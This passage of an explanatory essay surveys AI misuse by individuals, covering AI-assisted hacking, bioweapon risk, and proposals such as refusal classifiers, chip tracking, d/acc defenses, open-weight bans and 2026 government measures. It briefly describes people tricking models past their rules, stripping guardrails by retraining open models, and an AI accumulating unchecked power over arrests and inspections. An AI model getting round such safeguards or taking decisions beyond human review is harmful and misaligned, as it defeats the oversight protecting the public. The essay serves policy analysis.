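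Totals for all online crime don't settle the matter either. The FBI recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, a third more than in 2023, while the research company Chainalysis found that ransom payments fell by about a third in the same year. AI was still poor at hacking at the time, so online crime could rise or fall sharply without it. The evidence shows that some individuals misuse these tools and that AI lets each of them reach more victims, but not how many such individuals there are or whether AI has led more people to become one.

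### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders can run the same models on their own software and fix flaws before attackers find them. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) describes weekly sessions in which British officials used leading models to search the government's public code for unknown flaws and fix them. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

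A software fix protects nobody until people install it. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware used two months later to infect more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing fixes, but installing the fixes is slow. A hospital can't restart a scanner while a patient is in it, and a factory has to check that the update won't stop its machines. Some devices get no updates because their manufacturer has closed. Attackers can also learn from each published fix where the flaw was, and they can now act on that information within hours.

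In response to the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to install fixes within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet (summarized in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). Connecting fewer systems depends less on speed, because a system that outsiders cannot reach is harder to attack even if its owner never updates it.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now, because attackers can use it more freely (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses very little if their AI agent crashes a victim's server. But if a company's own agent shuts down the payroll system because of a false alarm, thousands of people don't get paid. Managers therefore want a person to approve such decisions, and a real attack continues while the agent waits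 for approval.

Attackers' advantage may not last. If AI searches the world's important software thoroughly enough, attackers could eventually run out of easy flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyberattacks. That would require programmers, who now let AI write much of their code, to add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones.

### What carries over to weapons that kill

Teenagers and mediocre thieves began misusing AI almost as soon as the tools were useful, which is at least a warning about technologies such as nanotechnology. Amodei's prediction that less able people will do harm once it becomes easy has come true for online crime.

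The motive for extortion mostly doesn't apply to mass killing. An extortionist needs victims who are alive and able to pay, and killing people draws more police attention without bringing in more money. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, though it is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Counting hackers would therefore greatly overestimate how many people would release a plague. Hardly any hackers seek mass death, but this is only mildly reassuring because hacking has been a poor way to cause it.

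Open models probably lag behind closed ones in biological advice too, so within a year a free model may explain to anyone what a company's restricted model can explain to a vetted researcher. Removing dangerous training data might work better for biology than for hacking. Hacking grows out of ordinary programming, whereas most customers would never notice if a model lacked information about handling dangerous viruses. Vaccine researchers would notice, so a company might have to keep a separate model for them.

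Defenses against hacking carry over badly to biological attacks. Once engineers fix a software flaw, they can send the same repair to every copy of the program in the world, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people one at a time. Owners can also restore a damaged computer from a backup, unless the attacker destroyed the backup first, as extortionists often try to do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts cyberattacks that cripple a country's financial system or infrastructure among the catastrophes that people could eventually recover from. A bad enough plague might leave too few survivors for society to recover.

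Attacks on computers can also endanger lives. In 2024 ransomware disrupted blood testing in London, and a hospital there later found that the delay had contributed to a patient's death, though the attackers apparently wanted only money. In November 2026 the NCSC warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)). Someone who wanted to kill people could attack hospitals, water supplies, or electricity in winter. He might kill hundreds or even thousands, but engineers would start repairing the damage within the first hour, and he would have to break into many separate systems to do the same to a whole country.

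## Since 2023: plans for a world where anyone can command advanced AI

Much AI safety research is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that solving alignment would not protect people from one another. He thinks the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give to whoever uses it, because a system that can work out how to end civilization is dangerous whether the system or its owner decides to do it.

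Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a deadly airborne virus and help release it. The usual reply is that an aligned AI would refuse, as the leading chatbots generally do now. He accepts that this works to some extent, but he does not expect every copy to refuse. Armies and some open-source developers won't want a system that withholds dangerous facts, and other people could remove a model's guardrails. A team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

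Nielsen also thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build, because anyone can check a model's understanding of the world against reality, whereas guardrails are an extra layer that depends on rules people disagree about. That is true, but training a leading model costs far more than a lone attacker could pay, so somebody else has to build one and then publish it, lose it or rent it to him. Fairly few organizations can train one, and most plans for preventing misuse try to influence them.

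More provocatively, Nielsen argues that alignment research may bring the danger closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge success, which drew money and talent into a race toward superintelligence. Nielsen still wants AI to be aligned. He compares the field to a swimmer who needs stronger arms but trains nothing else, and eventually gets slower. The ChatGPT example shows that a safety technique can help sell a product, but not how much later the race would have started without it, since companies would have had good commercial reasons to make their chatbots polite anyway.

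Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society will handle misuse in other ways, through police, controls on laboratory equipment and AI systems that help defenders. As a reason for optimism, he suggests that people in 5000 BCE would have predicted ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, but their descendants developed the rule of law and democracy. That took thousands of years, though, and institutions may have far less time to adapt to AI.

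### Refusals and monitoring by AI companies

In January 2026, Amodei described two layers of protection that Anthropic relies on. The company trains its Claude models never to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Because people can trick any model into breaking its rules, a separate program called a classifier looks for answers related to bioweapons and blocks them. Of the five conditions for a catastrophe, these protections mainly limit wide availability, because they keep the weapon out of reach of people who lack the skill to make it. The company can also stop an attacker beforehand if its monitoring reveals what he is doing.

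The classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A company could save that money by switching them off, and most customers would never notice. Amodei worries that companies will do this to undercut one another, since nothing requires them to keep the classifiers.

Gaps in coverage matter more than small flaws in the safeguards. Suppose that safeguards stop 99 percent of the attackers who use a protected model, but 20 percent of attackers use an unprotected one. Then

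share of attackers who still get help = 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 21 percent

Making the safeguards ten times better reduces this only to about 20 percent, while halving the share of attackers who use unprotected models reduces it to about 11 percent. These figures are invented, but one careful company could not solve the problem alone under any plausible figures.

Amodei therefore wants laws as well. He would start by requiring companies to be open about their models and safeguards, and add stricter rules as the evidence of danger becomes clearer. He thinks it may soon be time for a law aimed specifically at biological weapons. He doubts most international agreements on AI will work, but makes an exception for biological weapons because even dictators don't want bioterrorism. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers the essay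 more worth reading for these remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei later asked for more, writing in an essay that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks. Cremieux quotes the essay in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*.

This plan gives the companies power, because their software inspects what millions of people ask and their staff decide which biologists count as legitimate. A wrong decision might only delay a researcher, but outsiders can do little to check how a company uses this power or whether its safeguards are switched on, as Anthropic's lapse with its contractors showed.

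### Keeping strong models and chips away from attackers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI much as they treat the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now the head of AI at Meta. Their best-known idea is that rival states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Such threats are much less effective against terrorists, so the strategy also tries to limit what terrorists can obtain. Like refusals, these limits are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available.

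Hendrycks and colleagues begin with AI chips, which they compare to enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses that identify each chip and its buyer, and inspectors would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also help to establish its own location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A chip that answers a landmark's signal within one millisecond must therefore be within 150 kilometers of the landmark, because the signal travels both ways. A chip in the wrong country could shut itself down. Chips might also need regular permission to keep running, like the locked nanofactory that Phoenix and Treder proposed in 2003.

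AI companies would also have to protect their models' weights (the trained parameters), because anyone who stole them could run the models without safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues would secure the weights against terrorists and rogue employees, but not against superpowers. They think stronger security would take years and drive away many researchers, since more than a tenth of those at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals.

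The third part is checking customers' identities. A verified virologist could get answers that an anonymous user could not, and someone who lost access for misuse would have trouble returning under another name. Developers would also be presumed partly responsible if someone used their model to cause mass harm, which would give them a financial reason to keep improving their safeguards.

Chip tracking makes the most sense against a state or a large group that wants to train its own model. A lone attacker can use a chatbot or rent computing power, so identity checks are more relevant to him. They would catch people with a known history of violence or of trying to misuse AI, but many attackers have no such history.

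The plan would also give a lot of power to the governments that control the chip supply. A government that can switch off stolen chips might also be able to switch off those of a rival company or a disobedient ally.

Hendrycks and colleagues want their plan to provide time for protecting infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment, and they admit that it is "not a permanent solution". The comparison with uranium is weakest on this point, because physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas better software and hardware keep making the same AI abilities cheaper. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, estimates that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now.

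### Building the defenses first

Buterin prefers to prepare for a world in which attackers get powerful tools. He calls his approach "d/acc", which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). He argues that people should speed up the technologies that protect them, and choose ones that don't require handing control to a central authority. This approach aims to prevent the last of the five conditions, that defenses fail after an attack.

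He illustrates it with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of sewage and social media has stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time, people update their pocket air testers to detect the new virus, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, and the disease dies out within two months.

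The reason such partial measures can work is that an outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that a virus would normally spread from each person to four others, that clean air halves this, and that the 60 percent who follow the advice pass it to nobody. Then

new infections per case = 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

With the clean air, the number of new cases per round falls by about 90 percent over ten rounds of infection. Without it, each case would lead to 1.6 others, and the number would grow about 110-fold over the same period. The inputs are again invented, but the calculation shows why Buterin's plan doesn't need a perfect filter or a fully cooperative public.

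Nielsen's comparison with fire safety supports the same strategy, since people protect buildings instead of making matches safe. In his 2026 essay, he called this strategy "external alignment". One of the more speculative ideas he mentions comes from Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the company Red Queen Bio. People would wear devices that detect a new germ and adjust their immune systems to fight it as they encounter it.

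These defenses work without anyone having to identify the attacker. Clean air protects people equally well against a virus from a cult, a laboratory accident or a bat. It also protects them if an attacker got instructions from a model without safeguards.

Amodei is less hopeful. He supports air disinfection, early detection and faster vaccines, but points out that a germ spreads by itself while defenders have to organize millions of people. He expects prevention to remain the main protection for now. His objection applies strongly to vaccines, which people can make only after they have identified the germ, but much less to ventilation, which would already be running when the attack began. However, somebody has to pay for ventilation in advance, in buildings all over the world, and markets tend to supply too little safety of this kind.

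A defense also has to suit the weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry about swarms of insect-sized drones carrying poison or explosives, against which clean air would be useless. They calculate that one for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. They accidentally halve the volume of each drone, but even with the correct figure,

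8 billion × 32 cubic centimeters ≈ 256,000 cubic meters

which is almost exactly the volume of the hangar they use as an example. At present, attacking with drones is much cheaper than stopping them. So d/acc needs a working defense against each serious kind of attack, while an attacker needs only one that still works.

It is also uncertain how decentralized the defenses could be. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that a large group can build everything a small group can, and more. For example, anyone can put a solar panel on a roof, but only a large industry can make one. Air testers and vaccines might be similar. This is partly reassuring, because a country can always outbuild a lone attacker. But even defenses designed to avoid central control may therefore depend on a few large producers.

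In case powerful AI arrives before the defenses do, Buterin suggests two stopgaps. One is legal liability, which could fall on users, companies that offer AI and developers. He would also consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. The owner of a badly protected laboratory will fear a lawsuit even though an attacker who expects to die will not.

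The other is a "soft pause", in which industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies each signed a new permission every week. If any of the three refused, the world would lose 90 to 99 percent of its AI computing power, ideally for a year or two. The permission would apply to every chip at once, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. A pause could delay more dangerous models, but it would not stop someone from using a small model they already had, because Buterin deliberately leaves out consumer hardware.

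### Agreements before anyone has won the race

MacAskill and Moorhouse are mainly concerned about speed. They think that once AI can do research as well as people, it will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Some people think it is pointless to prepare for anything except misalignment, because nothing else will matter if superintelligence turns against humans, and if it doesn't, it can solve the remaining problems.

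MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. They include nanotechnology because they expect it late in the process, though they would like a few people to become experts now. Other dangers may arrive before AI can help with them. For example, an AI able to help someone make a plague could easily exist before one able to protect the world from it. Superintelligent advisers might draft a treaty in an afternoon, but treaties would still be slow because human governments would have to trust each other enough to sign them.

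Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will be ahead. Suppose that a country has a 20 percent chance of winning the race and controlling everything. It could instead agree to a guaranteed 20 percent share. The average outcome is the same, but most people would rather have the guarantee, because the first part of a fortune is worth more to them than the last. If the value of a share grows with its square root, for instance,

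guaranteed 20 percent share: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

20 percent chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 = 0.20

The guarantee is then worth more than twice as much. After the race, the winner would no longer have this reason to share.

Such a bargain would restrain individuals only indirectly. Countries that fear losing everything to a rival have little reason to slow down and add safeguards, or to let foreigners inspect their laboratories. If they trusted each other more, they could agree on which abilities no company may sell and how to look for secret weapons work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could help by examining both sides' secrets and forgetting everything except the final terms. The two writers want as many people as possible to have access to superintelligent help, with exceptions for dangerous knowledge such as how to design a biological weapon.

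Their plan would therefore address two of the five conditions, by making weapons less available and attackers easier to stop beforehand. It gives power to the governments that negotiate the agreements, and smaller countries might have little say. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that a promise to share power is very hard to make credible. The plan may also take too long. Amodei has complained that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress may need to pass a law.

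### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are a problem for all four plans, though less so for defenses than for the others. A company that runs its own model can add a filter when it discovers a flaw, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of this, and it can't take the model back.

The company could leave dangerous material out of the training data, but others can put it back. Nielsen's example is Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers excluded every virus that infects animals, plants or fungi, and the model is very bad at designing viruses that infect humans. But they published the weights and the training code, and warned that further training might undo the protection. Gene therapy often uses modified human viruses to carry genes into patients, so someone will probably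 do that training for good medical reasons. If they publish the retrained model, an attacker would only need to download it.

At hacking, the best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If the gap in biology is similar, restrictions on closed models give the world roughly half a year to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears. Chip controls might lengthen the delay, because companies need huge numbers of chips to train the strongest open models. For now, the controls also force most people to rent hardware to run such a model, which gives rental companies a chance to check who their customers are. Buterin's five-year estimate suggests that this chance is also temporary.

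Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They think publication could be worse than theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than governments to use biological weapons. But expert-level capability is hard to measure. OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on a written test in 2025, and open-weight models have probably reached that level since. Yet most novices who had the leading models of that year failed in the laboratory. A limit based on written tests might ban models that people have already downloaded, but waiting for proof that a model helps in the laboratory might delay a ban until it is too late.

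The case for openness is strong in most other areas. Outside researchers can examine an open model for flaws, and users can keep it if the company fails or a government cuts them off. If only a few companies had the best AI, everyone else would have to trust them. Buterin thinks secrecy in medicine has damaged public trust, and he wants vaccine designs and medical devices to be open. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he favors a security-focused open-source movement over closed and proprietary companies.

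Some people go further and oppose all restrictions on chips and models, including mandatory tests for weapons abilities, arguing that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this position "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy". Their own rule is to spread a technology widely if it favors defense and restrict it if it favors catastrophic attacks. That rule supports publishing models for programming, teaching and most science, but not detailed help with pandemic viruses. Most of the arguments for openness would still apply to a model that lacked this knowledge, though somebody could train it back in.

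### What governments had done by December 2026

The main American measure is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies and President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

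The accord's auditing provision is the part most relevant to individual misuse. For example, an auditor could have discovered that Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors. Whether auditors will check such things depends on standards that do not exist yet. The accord also does not affect models that people have already downloaded or that Chinese companies publish.

Three major proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the news publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in other ways:

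- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The power to block a model is the most important provision against misuse, especially if the government can use it before a company publishes the weights. The liability rule may matter less than it appears to, because it concerns unintended actions and might not cover an AI that intentionally gives a murderer the help he asked for. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models continue to trail closed models by the current lag, they would by then have passed today's best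 closed models.

Anthropic had circulated a weaker bill of its own, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under that bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An imminent risk of misuse would be hard to show, because the evidence would usually be test results, with no known attacker or date.

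China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, and its commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But the draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that is already public, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). The rules might slow a foreign company that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own computers, but they would barely affect a person abroad who used that model through its website or downloaded an open model.

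A series of talks between the US and Chinese governments is the closest thing to the early bargain that MacAskill and Moorhouse want. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Neither country has publicly committed to keeping dangerous models away from individuals.

### Who should have the power to refuse

All of these measures leave people in charge, at least formally. In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should always stay in charge. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Wang and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favored keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains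 Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

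The distinction between performing tasks and governing is sensible, but preventing misuse could gradually erode it. Classifiers already block dangerous answers without human approval, and few people would call that governing. But if an AI also closed accounts, chose which laboratories to inspect and told the police whom to arrest, it would have much of the power of Yudkowsky's Sysop, even though each of these is a task. Officials would also be tempted to stop reviewing its decisions, because an attack might not leave time for human review.

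Human control has dangers too. Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about powerful groups using AI to seize control than about individuals using it to destroy. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an army and bureaucracy of loyal AI systems would remove this check. Tools for stopping terrorists could easily help build such a dictatorship, since software that finds people planning an attack could also find people planning a protest.

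Buterin objects to centralized safety on related grounds, arguing that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He notes that government-funded research may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, though the virus's origin is still in dispute. Nielsen proposes that people who work on safety ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defenses elsewhere. Clean air does much better by that test than refusals and identity checks.

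The objection about power is strongest against measures that could be used to control people in general, such as the ability to switch off anyone's chips or read everyone's conversations. It is much weaker against a narrow rule that bars AI models from providing instructions for making a pandemic virus, because enforcing that rule gives a government very little control over its citizens.

Doing nothing to stop individuals from misusing the technology would not keep power dispersed for long either. Buterin warns that where attack is easy, there is a constant risk that someone will pose as everyone's protector and stay in charge permanently. If a plague killed millions of people, many of the survivors would probably support a government that proposed Bostrom's panopticon.
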